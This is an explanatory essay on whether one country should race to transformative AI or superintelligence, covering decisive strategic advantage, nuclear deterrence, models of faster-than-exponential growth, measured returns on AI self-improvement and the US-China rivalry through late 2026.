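# One Country First or All Together: The Ethics of National and Cooperative Paths to Transformative AI

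## What does it mean for one country to reach the singularity first?

A nationalistic singularity is a period of extremely fast change, driven by artificial intelligence (AI), that one country reaches before the others and keeps for itself. The phrase comes from Zoltan Istvan, an American futurist and presidential candidate for the Transhumanist Party, who wrote about the idea in 2015 for Motherboard, Vice's technology site. Transhumanists want people to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, so much of the essay is about brain implants and uploading. Its more ordinary worry is that a state with the most powerful technology ever built might keep others from using it, and that nobody might be able to stop that state from doing as it liked.

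Governments now argue about a version of this question. In September 2026 President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States must win its AI race with China. A day later his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that Washington rejects any "globalist scheme of control" of AI, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. Other people want allies to build the most powerful systems together, or want rivals to join them, or want nobody to build such systems for now.

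### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. Both terms are defined by capability, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effects on the economy and on power, which must be at least comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution. A system that automated most scientific research but failed at much else might be transformative without being AGI, and an AGI too expensive to run at scale might transform very little.

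An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the making of better AI. Suppose one generation of systems takes twelve months to build and helps its makers so much that the next takes six, the one after that three, and so on. Any number of generations would then fit into two years, since 12 + 6 + 3 + … never exceeds 24. No real process could run like that for long, because making chips, supplying electricity and running experiments all take time. And if each improvement is harder to find than the last, the intervals may get longer. Much of the disagreement over whether an explosion will happen is about whether AI would speed up research more than these obstacles slow it down.

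"Singularity" is the loosest of these terms. In arguments about states, it usually means the period of extremely fast change that an intelligence explosion would bring. Istvan collected some older definitions. Vernor Vinge, who spread the idea in the 1990s, defined it as the moment when growing superintelligence makes human models of the world obsolete. Ray Kurzweil of Google defined it as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. Istvan himself defined it more narrowly, as the point at which a human mind vastly increases its intelligence by physically merging with technology. Under that definition, a person either goes through the singularity or stays outside it, which is why access matters so much in his essay.

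American officials have complicated the terminology by using "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence in general. Walker (2026) reported in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* that Trump announced on 22 September 2026 that all United States documents would use the new term, because the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". Trump signed an executive order to that effect a week later. The order, published in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the new term the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. That definition, summarised in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'*, covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans set, which would seem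 to include spam filters.

The order changed no statute and put no duties on private parties, as the law firm Arnold & Porter pointed out in *What's In A Name?* (2026). It gave the president's science adviser until late November to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress could enact. By 1 December the White House had a web page titled *Lead the World in SI*, which listed an "SI Action Plan" among the president's achievements. A year earlier it had called the same document America's AI Action Plan. So an official claim to lead in "super intelligence" is a claim to lead in AI. The older sense is still used, sometimes in the same political dispute. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) mentions a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders to ban the development of superintelligence, by which he plainly does not mean AI in general.

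### Istvan's essay

Istvan was responding to an argument he had made himself in March 2015, in Motherboard's *A Global Arms Race to Create a Superintelligent AI Is Looming*. He called it the AI Imperative. A superintelligent AI could control all other technologies and their development worldwide, he argued, so the first nation to produce one would probably rule the world indefinitely. Nations should therefore do all they can to develop it. Istvan, a candidate at the time, wrote, "I also want AI to belong exclusively to America," in a passage quoted in *Transhumanist Nationalism and AI Politics*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong. He hoped that America would share the nonmilitary benefits, and he asked readers to imagine the same AI in North Korea, Iran or an increasingly authoritarian Russia.

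The comments on that article set him thinking about what would happen to everybody else. In his view the singularity needs two things, a superintelligence and a way of merging people with it. If one nation owned the first, and the second became practical, that nation would control the way in. It might then offer its citizens the chance to upload their minds into machines, something Istvan thought could be possible within 15 to 20 years. He raised these questions:

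- What if America created the AI first and then pursued a singularity exclusively for Americans?
- What if a government let only the very rich connect to its superintelligence, or only high-ranking party officials? How would Vladimir Putin handle such power, when anyone with a connection could probably rewrite nuclear codes and shut down power plants?
- Could individuals or companies patent the route, or sell one-way trips?
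- Would an uploaded person and the biological original both go on living, could they deal with each other, or would the law make people choose?
- How could those who stayed on Earth protect themselves from someone who had gone through and decided that they were not worth keeping, or wanted to enslave them?

Most of this list does not depend on uploading. A government with a superintelligence in an ordinary data centre could give access only to its citizens, only to the rich, or only to members of its own party.

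Istvan said that he was only describing how things might go, not calling any of it moral or immoral. Yet he also called national control of the singularity "potentially morally dubious" and ended by frowning on the whole idea, as he did on an omnipotent God, because he did not want any single entity or group to have that much power over another. This is an odd conclusion for the author of the AI Imperative, and he did not reconcile the two.

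The essay contains a second tension. Under the name "Singularity Disparity", Istvan predicted that the first person or group to reach the singularity would do whatever was necessary to hold back everyone after them and keep their power for good. A few paragraphs later, he took comfort in the thought that there might be many singularities. The people who went first might soon lose interest in the Earth, and then there would be little wrong, on the surface, with a national singularity, because other nations could have their own in time. These predictions can't both be true of the same event. Others can have their own singularity only if the first arrivals can't or don't hold them back, in which case being first gives only a head start. The outcome depends largely on whether the first country gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate every rival. Istvan barely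 addressed whether a country would be justified in pursuing such a lead, even if it were attainable.

### Before and after 2015

In 2009, after four weeks in China, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought that the country could take the lead in AGI if it recruited enough foreign experts. It had plenty of mathematically strong students, low costs for educated labour and a central government able to move money quickly. As a citizen of the United States and Brazil, he was not much worried by this, because he wanted researchers everywhere to publish their AGI code for anyone to use. He wrote that AGI was so important that it should be developed by humanity as a whole, "not by a small group or even a single nation". He did worry that a government, Chinese or not, would seize the first AGI for its own parochial ends. He proposed open code as a way to avoid this, but admitted that it did not guarantee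 safety.

By 2017 journalists were asking the question in nearly Istvan's terms. In Axios' *The war to create the singularity*, two of the experts expected the breakthrough in China and one, Ian Bremmer of the Eurasia Group, in the United States. Bremmer also doubted that any government could effectively regulate the companies doing the work. In *Beyond MAD?*, Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy (2018) looked to the history of transformative technologies for ways to manage an AGI arms race.

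In *AI Nationalism* (2018), the investor Ian Hogarth gave the political side its name and predicted that progress in machine learning would push governments into an accelerating race. He expected this because the technology would create vast businesses while destroying millions of jobs, change warfare, and eventually speed up science. A leading state might, for example, be the first to get a working fusion reactor. Unlike Istvan in March 2015, Hogarth did not recommend such a race. He called nationalism a dangerous path and hoped that countries would later treat AI as a global public good.

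### From one company to every state

These writers had quite different arrangements in mind, and "first" means something different in each. The arrangements fit roughly on a scale from the fewest states with a say to the most.

| Path | Who controls the system | What coming first would mean |
|---|---|---|
| A private company in one country | Its executives and owners, under that country's laws | A company is ahead, and its home government has whatever hold the law gives it |
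| A state-run national project | One government | The government itself is ahead |
| A coalition of allies | Several friendly governments | A bloc is ahead of the states outside it |
| A joint project including rivals | Governments that would otherwise compete | No member is ahead of another, provided that they really share control |
| A moratorium, an agreed halt to a defined kind of AI development | Nobody, since nobody builds the system | Only someone who broke or stayed outside the agreement could come first |

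The top row describes 2026. Companies build the leading models, and a company's lead is not yet a government's. For example, Hogarth recalled that more than 4,000 Google employees protested against the company's work for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew the contract. A company's nationality can also be hard to determine. Hogarth's main example was DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google. If DeepMind reached the singularity first, it is not obvious whether Britain or America would have done so. It would help to know which government could give the company binding orders and where the computers were located.

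The change from the first row to the second is gradual. Hogarth listed ways a state can advance its interests in AI, roughly from the most common to the rarest. Paying for research and shaping standards came first. Further down, a government invests in key companies, becomes a major customer of theirs, and blocks foreign takeovers, investment and partnerships. Nationalisation came last, and he expected more activity at that end of the list. China was further along in 2018, with talk of the state taking 1% "special management shares" in its technology firms. The United States has since moved the same way, at least in hardware. On its *Lead the World in SI* page, the White House counts a deal for 10% of the chipmaker Intel among its successes.

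The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an order from Trump, set up something closer to a national project. It compares this coordinated effort in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The comparison is somewhat overstated, because the mission's stated purpose is to speed up science with AI, not to build a government superintelligence.

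A coalition appeals to countries without a leading company. Hogarth quoted the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who feared that most countries would have to bargain with either China or the United States and would become economically dependent on it. Joining a coalition would not by itself prevent that dependence. If the coalition reached the singularity first but the laboratory and most of the chips were in one member's territory, the victory might in practice belong to that member.

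In March 2015, Istvan considered a strong form of the joint path, in which humanity would first unite under one flag and one elected government and then create the intelligence together. He liked the idea, but he expected superintelligence within 10 to 20 years and thought that nobody would push hard for world government in that time. A joint project could require much less, since states can run a laboratory together without merging. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of his article expected the builder to be either an international consortium or America. Goertzel's proposal is hard to place on the scale from national to joint projects, because open publication gives everyone the system without any agreement between states.

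A moratorium belongs at the far end because it works only if every serious contender takes part, though one country can stop alone. In *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, Landes describes companion bills in the US Congress, from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, that would restrict systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process is running. Violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. Both bills were in committee in November 2026. Even if they passed, they would bind only one country, and a wider halt would require at least an agreement with China.

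Every row leaves open which milestone a country must reach first, and people who say that their country must be first seldom specify one. A country could have the first AGI in a laboratory but be second to put it to work in factories and ministries. Its companies could also start an intelligence explosion without noticing for some months.

### Who is ahead in late 2026

The United States leads and China is its main rival, but the size of the gap depends on how it is measured. Dan Wang, writing in November for the Hoover Institution in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put the American laboratories six to nine months ahead, with roughly seven times China's computing capacity. Stanford's 2026 AI Index showed the best American model leading by only 2.7% in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, and the Stanford researchers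 judged the gap in performance "effectively closed". China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a state newspaper, put the gap at around 3% in October and called that the lowest on record, so it presumably used a different data series from Stanford's. The estimates in months and percentages can both be right, since two models may score almost the same on a test while the weaker one's makers still need half a year to match the stronger on harder work. China leads in other areas, including research papers, patents and industrial robots, and according to SAN's *The US is winning the AI race* it added about ten times as much electricity-generating capacity as the United States in 2025.

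## Would being first give a country lasting power over the others?

Dan Wang estimates that the American laboratories have a lead of six to nine months, which would matter little in most industries. People who think it could matter a great deal in AI usually have in mind what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence* (2014) defines this as a level of technological and other advantages that would enable its holder to achieve "complete world domination". A country that could dominate the world but chose not to would still have this advantage. The definition is demanding, since a country able to impose its will on every state except one well-armed rival would not meet it.

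Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that anyone would gain such an advantage, but they set out the usual argument for it. On this reasoning, AGI would automate most or all labour, and large groups of AGI systems working together would speed up economic and technological progress. A country with a massive lead in both could turn it into military superiority, or might not need to fight if its economy outgrew everyone else's.

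### The military route

The main obstacle to conquest is that some of the countries worth conquering have nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon discussed this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, a collection from the American research organisation RAND. Following Thomas Schelling, he argued that nuclear weapons changed war mainly because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. An invader with swarms of AI-guided drones might win every battle and still lose several cities. To dominate a nuclear-armed state, a country would have to keep the weapons from reaching their targets. AI might help in several ways, and the other side could respond to each:

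- It might break into the systems that carry orders to the nuclear forces, and disable them or take them over. Fearon's answer is to cut those systems off from outside networks completely.
- It might find forces that a state has hidden. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that AI-based intelligence could locate warheads, missiles and submarines well enough to make a preventive strike much less risky. The defender could use decoys and move its forces at random. Even a superintelligence could not predict a coin that a general tosses in private.
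- It might make missile defence nearly perfect. But nuclear weapons don't have to arrive by missile. Traffickers get huge volumes of drugs across borders, and Fearon suggests that a state could smuggle in small nuclear devices the same way and put them in place in advance.

The attacker also needs to succeed against almost every weapon at once. Suppose that a state has 100 weapons and that the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 100 is about 37%. An attack on the command system is more tempting because it could disable every weapon together, without a separate success against each. But the attacker could not test such a plan under real conditions, and Fearon doubts that a leader could learn from simulations how far to trust it. He also cites Edward Geist's stronger claim that results in theoretical computer science rule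 out combining sensor data well enough for a reliable disarming strike.

Fearon is not sure what anyone could do if AI could brainwash or extort the officials in charge of the weapons, or the country's leaders. But he objects to arguments that assume AGI could have any power the laws of physics allow, because no policy could guard against all such powers.

I think that his case is strong against a sudden, clean victory over a well-prepared nuclear state, and weaker elsewhere.

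Most of the countermeasures would take time, which a state that fell behind within months might not have. Most countries also have no nuclear weapons and can rely on deterrence only if an ally's arsenal protects them. Fearon concludes only that AGI will not make it much easier to take large amounts of territory from a nuclear-armed state. That would be enough to prevent complete world domination, but one country could still have enormous power over most of the others.

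A country with better weapon designs would also have to build the weapons in large numbers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Ding and Dafoe, who concluded from earlier general-purpose technologies that a country is unlikely to turn AI advances quickly into military dominance. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm requires factories and thousands of small decisions by people who may disagree, and production could take some time if robotics progresses slowly.

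### Why the shape of growth matters

The economic route does not require attacking anyone. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines this route. Forethought, the research organisation that published it, describes its conclusions as speculative and lightly held. The argument starts from the difference between two kinds of growth.

Economies have recently grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If two countries grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio of their outputs stays constant. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, and it still would be after a century of equal growth. Likewise, if output in two countries doubles every 12 months and one is six months behind, the leader always produces about 1.41 times as much.

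After AGI, growth might become faster than exponential, because a country could spend its output on more AI labour, which would produce more output, which would pay for still more labour. (Forethought notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.) A simple formula for such growth is

output = 1/(T − t)

where t is the date and T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Now let a follower take exactly the same path with a delay of L, so that its output is 1/(T + L − t). Dividing the leader's output by the follower's gives

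ratio = (T + L − t)/(T − t) = 1 + L/(T − t)

The delay stays the same, but the ratio grows as T approaches:

| Months before T | Ratio with a 6-month delay | Ratio with a 9-month delay | Exponential growth, 6-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.25 | 1.38 | 1.41 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.41 |
| 6 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 7 | 10 | 1.41 |

This example is only an illustration. No economy can become infinite, so growth must fall below the curve at some point before T. If that happens six months before T, a six-month delay leaves the leader with twice the follower's output. If it happens one month before T, the leader has seven times the follower's output. The example also assumes that the follower neither copies the leader nor runs short of something the leader has.

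*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines when the curve would break. Most models of an intelligence explosion treat improvement as continuous, but in practice an AI system has to finish helping to build its successor before the successor can help with the next one. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time. He proves that capability can reach infinity by a finite date only if the generation time falls towards zero fast enough. If the generation time has any minimum, even a few days, capability stays finite at every date, however much each generation improves on the last.

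The time a loop of AI improvement takes probably has a minimum. Some loops take seconds, such as an AI system rewriting the software around it, but Ord expects these to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes. Improving pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from data, takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines might take decades. He therefore finds it plausible that progress would speed up for a while, settle into much faster exponential growth, and then level off at some ceiling.

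The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's would rise while progress was speeding up, as in the table, and level off once both countries were growing at the same new rate. It might level off at a very high value, even if growth never came close to infinite. Suppose that capability used to double every 12 months and that AI makes progress ten times faster, so that capability now doubles every 1.2 months. A six-month delay, which used to equal half a doubling, now equals five, and the ratio rises from 1.41 to 32.

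Once technology reaches its ceiling, the leader can no longer advance and the follower could catch up, so a technological lead does not last by itself. Forethought suggests that a country could turn a temporary lead into a lasting advantage by taking resources that nobody yet owns, especially in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output might claim a similar share of the solar system during its lead and keep it after others had matched its technology. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60% of output could take much more than 60% of those resources.

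### Trade, factories and copying

The simplest version of the economic argument leaves out trade. Countries that trade with each other grow as one bloc, and the largest bloc pulls ahead. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the countries that produce the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world.

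The United States might come to produce more than half of world output through its lead in AI. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the American share from a quarter to about 70%. Since a quarter share can't rise eightfold, the estimate presumably multiplies American output relative to everyone else's. The United States and its allies already produce more than half together. But a bloc that outgrows everyone else could later split in the same way. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Forethought thinks that a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could prevent such a split.

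No country is self-sufficient either. America would struggle to make advanced chips without machines from ASML, a Dutch company. Forethought replies that if a sudden break in trade cut everyone's output to a third, a country with more than half of total output would still have more than half. That country could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to do so to get better terms. But it is generous to assume equal losses, since a country that lacks one essential machine might lose far more than its rivals.

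Physical production may be a harder limit. Forethought gives the example of a company that owns $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months to overtake the rest of the world's $400 trillion. Its capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. Forethought estimates that capital would double about once a year just after AGI, which would give the company about $1.7 trillion after nine months. Forethought later added that faster doubling was more plausible if an intelligence explosion in software came first. A country would start with far more capital than this company, but its growth would also depend on how fast factories and robots could build more of themselves.

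Forethought is most convinced by the objection that other countries could copy the leader's technology. China and Japan grew quickly in the twentieth century partly by adopting technology that others had worked hard to develop, and the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Commerce would spread the technology further. American AI systems might be most valuable when they instruct workers in existing German factories, and the new robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop American companies from making very profitable sales. Forethought thinks this would take a large, well-coordinated effort and would conflict with values many Americans hold, apart from whether the resulting power could be legitimate. A group that had seized power in a coup might make the effort, as might a coalition of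 allies trying to outgrow authoritarian states.

One way to copy a model is to steal it. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, no AI company can currently stop a capable state from doing so. They place the companies at level two or three on a common five-level security scale, where level five means withstanding the highest-priority operations of the best-resourced states. A thief would still need the skill and computers to run the model and improve it. Rivals can also learn from a model without stealing it, by training their own systems on its answers.

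On LessWrong, a commenter on *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AI systems did the research, because no human would know the important secrets and there would be nobody to bribe or recruit. The commenter also argued that a country deep into an intelligence explosion would be much harder to hack, and thought that even a small nation could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or possibly months, if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. The reply about leaks and spying is reasonable for the later stages, but it doesn't address models stolen before then, and it assumes that the AI systems themselves would not leak.

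More generally, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question how far ahead a country would need to be. There may be no level of AI that can defeat anyone at the level just below, though advocates of racing seem to imagine one. An AI at level 30 might overwhelm a country whose best system is at level 15 but not one whose best system is at level 29. A short lead would then be decisive only if something widened it, most likely the feedback loop in AI research.

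### How large the lead is, and how strong the loop

Wang's estimate of six to nine months is the easiest to use of the current estimates of the American lead because it is a delay and can go straight into the formula, unlike the percentage gaps in test scores.

Even the estimate in months may be a poor guide to a period of much faster change. Public comparisons can't include systems that companies keep to themselves. The delay may also be short partly because Chinese developers learn from American models, so it could lengthen if American companies stopped releasing them. On Wang's figures, China has about a seventh of America's computing capacity, so it might progress more slowly rather than follow the same path six months later. But China's lead in industrial robots and new electricity supply would help it wherever factories and power were the limit.

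The best available attempt to measure the loop comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating by itself, with no growth in the number of human researchers or in computing power. Their condition is that three quantities, multiplied together, exceed one:

- how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster
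- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve

They set the first at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They set the last at 6.5, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. At that value, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points. The loop sustains itself if those seven points are enough to triple research effort, which takes roughly 15% more effort per point.

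The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, the evidence for any gain in engineers' productivity was inconclusive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain, which is about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, so the true return may be lower still. They also think the return per point has been rising, which an average over the whole period would hide.

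The comparison between 9% and 15% is sensitive to its assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. With that number and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than the calculation assumes, the threshold rises again.

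Computing power could also slow the loop. In 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs, and faster-thinking AI researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish. Bottlenecks can also appear within the algorithms. If two parts of a process use equal amounts of computing power and AI cuts one of them to almost nothing, the whole process becomes only about twice as efficient. In an August 2025 survey, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective compute, which combines hardware with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave 8%.

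None of these figures measures power over other countries. Cunningham and colleagues expect any acceleration to come first in tasks that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. A country could pull far ahead in those without gaining much in factories or on a battlefield. But they warn that small gaps in technical skill between countries could become large gaps in power.

Ord adds that nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from measurements over a limited stretch, because the returns may change further along. His paper is theoretical and doesn't estimate how strong the loop is today. He suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training on tasks with checkable answers. If those times stop falling, the ratio between leader and follower should eventually stop growing, provided each generation improves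 on the last by about the same factor.

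## Is a country justified in trying to be first?

A country with a large lead in AI could have great power over other countries even if it could never conquer them. Some people want their own country to have that power, mainly because they fear who else might get it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known case for this view in *Situational Awareness* (2024), arguing that superintelligence would be the most powerful weapon ever built and that the United States had to reach it before China.

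Others soon made parts of the same case. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed an "entente" of democracies. The coalition would gain "robust military superiority" and share the benefits of AI with more and more countries in return for their support, according to passages quoted by Mateusz, who analysed the arguments for racing at the research group Convergence Analysis. A month later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, left development to private companies and concentrated on removing obstacles for them.

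### The argument

Put together, the case for a national lead has five premises:

1. Somebody will build superintelligence, whatever any one country decides.
2. The country that builds it first will have great power to shape the world.
3. Some countries would use that power much worse than others.
4. A country with a comfortable lead can slow down at dangerous moments and make its systems safe.
5. A country that holds back alone only hands the lead to a rival.

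The conclusion is that a country likely to use the power fairly well is justified in trying to be first.

All five premises could be true and the conclusion still false, because the attempt might change what rivals do and how careful everybody is. Mateusz separates two claims that advocates tend to run together. One is that American dominance would be good, other things being equal. The other is that trying for it would still be America's best option after China had reacted. A rough condition for the attempt to be worthwhile is

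(fall in the chance that a worse country wins) × (harm if it wins) > (rise in the chance of catastrophe) × (harm of a catastrophe)

Here a catastrophe means a war or a loss of control over AI. If a worse country's victory would be a tenth as bad as a catastrophe, racing is justified only if it lowers that country's chance of winning by more than ten percentage points for each point of catastrophic risk it adds. Game-theoretic models of AI races are attempts to estimate how much risk racing adds. The five premises are mostly about the left-hand side.

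Aschenbrenner supports the claim about power with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years better destroyed it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive. Mateusz uses Iraq too, along with Vietnam and Afghanistan, to show the limits of such superiority. In all three, the United States was far stronger than its opponents and still failed to produce the governments it wanted. The examples are compatible, because better technology can destroy an army quickly without giving the victor much control over what follows. People who want to be first so that their values will shape the future need that control as well, and Mateusz notes that most of them don't describe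 how a country would turn military superiority into it.

### Is China racing?

The argument that America has to hurry to build superintelligence depends on the claim that a rival, in practice China, will build it soon even if America does not. In late 2026 it is easy to believe that somebody will build it, because several American companies are trying, but America can't cite its own companies as the reason it has to hurry.

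In 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that the Chinese government would mobilise once it understood what AGI meant for national power, though he did not say it was already racing. He thought it could then catch up by building more than America and stealing the algorithms. In ten years China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and Huawei's best AI chip was only two to three times worse per dollar than a comparable Nvidia chip. He concluded that America should plan for an all-out Chinese effort, which is reasonable but is not evidence that the effort exists. The Commission's recommendation had the same gap. As Mateusz recounts, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that its report cited no evidence that Beijing intended to use AGI to gain a decisive advantage.

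Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They do not see the level of secrecy and technology controls that accompanied the nuclear arms race, and Chinese leaders, at least in public, do not talk or act as if they were trying to beat America to it. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that people and organisations associated with the United States had created almost all of the narrative that China is racing for lasting dominance. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if Washington is frightened. Washington itself has not consistently acted as if it were in a race, since it has repeatedly loosened its export controls and allowed Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

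The Chinese government's published plans are mainly about using AI. In August 2025 it launched a programme called AI Plus. Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, a summary of a Foreign Policy article, gives the programme's targets as 70% penetration of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and adds that nobody quite knows what the percentages measure. By early December 2026, more than 30% of large industrial firms were using AI in production, according to ministry figures in 24 часа's *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай надхвърли 1,2 трилиона*. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, described Chinese officials as "obsessed with state control and adoption" and thought they were fighting a very different contest from the American one.

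This emphasis may partly reflect what China can currently do. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes it to constraints on the industry as well as to policy. A country short of advanced chips has good reason to stress the contests it can win, and it might stress others if it had more chips. The same ministry plans to work on high-performance chips, fundamental algorithms and world models, which are AI systems that learn to predict how their surroundings behave. All of these would also help China at the frontier.

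Chinese companies speak more openly than the government does. Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence in September 2025. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an NBC News report from the following month that China was starting to talk about the subject. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". The blogger's impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but do not yet think much about superintelligence.

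Alibaba's roadmap is weak evidence of the Chinese state's intentions, since the company has investors to impress and American companies have been making such promises for years. But the argument for a national lead doesn't require a secret Chinese government program. The best Chinese models are a few months behind the American ones, and if their developers carry on, one of them might reach superintelligence without anyone in the Chinese government having decided to race. Rendall and colleagues have good grounds to doubt that the Chinese state is racing, but they have not shown that China would stay behind if America stopped.

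Steady progress by Chinese companies is a reason for America to keep up, while a crash programme by the Chinese state would be a reason for an emergency effort. In the late 1950s Washington mistook the first kind of situation for the second. The US Air Force predicted, from what Soviet factories could produce, that Moscow would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, several hundred more than America planned to deploy. The estimate was wrong, but America had sped up its own programme because of it. An American crash programme in AI could have a worse effect, because it might persuade China to start a crash programme that it would not otherwise have begun.

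### Would some winners be much worse?

Aschenbrenner's main argument against an authoritarian winner is that superintelligence might make its dictatorship permanent, which no past dictatorship has been. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who may refuse to shoot or may join a coup, but robots built to obey one leader would do neither. AI could also watch each citizen for signs of disloyalty, with nearly perfect lie detection. A country that led the world could then impose the same system on others.

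He also cites the Chinese government's record of holding a million Uyghurs in camps, crushing Hong Kong's freedoms, conducting mass surveillance and threatening Taiwan. He admits that he does not know the government's intentions and that it might leave other countries alone. Anders Corr, a political analyst, shares the fear and calls the danger an "autocratic singularity". Corr's *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* calls on the G7 and NATO to set up a joint task force to carry out Amodei's strategy within months.

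It is easier to argue that an American lead would be safer than a Chinese one than to argue that it would be safe. Rendall and colleagues object that an American monopoly could empower a dictator inside America. The means of control that Aschenbrenner describes would work just as well there, since obedient robots would free a president from depending on the army, just as they would a party secretary. Aschenbrenner partly concedes this, writing that anyone with such power would find it hard to resist using it, but he hopes that the American constitution would hold.

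Amodei gave a more specific answer in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he thinks democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He rules out mass surveillance and propaganda against their own people. He finds autonomous weapons harder to judge, and worries most that too few people would have their "fingers on the button". These limits are sensible, but somebody has to enforce them against the government that owns the weapons. Courts and legislatures do this now, partly because governments need the cooperation of many people who respect those institutions, and AI could make governments need those people less.

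A second doubt is that elections and courts protect the people who can vote and sue, but do much less for people abroad. Democracies have fought unjust wars. Even if American institutions kept a president from becoming a tyrant at home, they might not stop him from coercing other countries. This weakens the democratic argument, but the two possible winners are still not equal. A government that already censors its own people, and that voters can't remove, starts with fewer restraints of every kind. Americans can also criticize their government's foreign policy in public, and sometimes change it.

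In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard finds it unclear which capabilities China would lead in, by how much, or how a slightly better model would result in military domination. And if AI did become powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances, he sees no reason to assume the United States would still control it.

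### How the contest looks from China

Chinese officials and scholars usually talk about development, order and control rather than a struggle between democracy and autocracy. In October 2026 the Party leadership and the State Council issued guidelines meant to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable" while spreading it through industry. VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation* explains that their idea of safety includes keeping politically sensitive information out of AI output, as well as preventing cyberattacks and loss of control. Chinese regulators treat these aims as one policy, but American critics fear the political censorship it includes.

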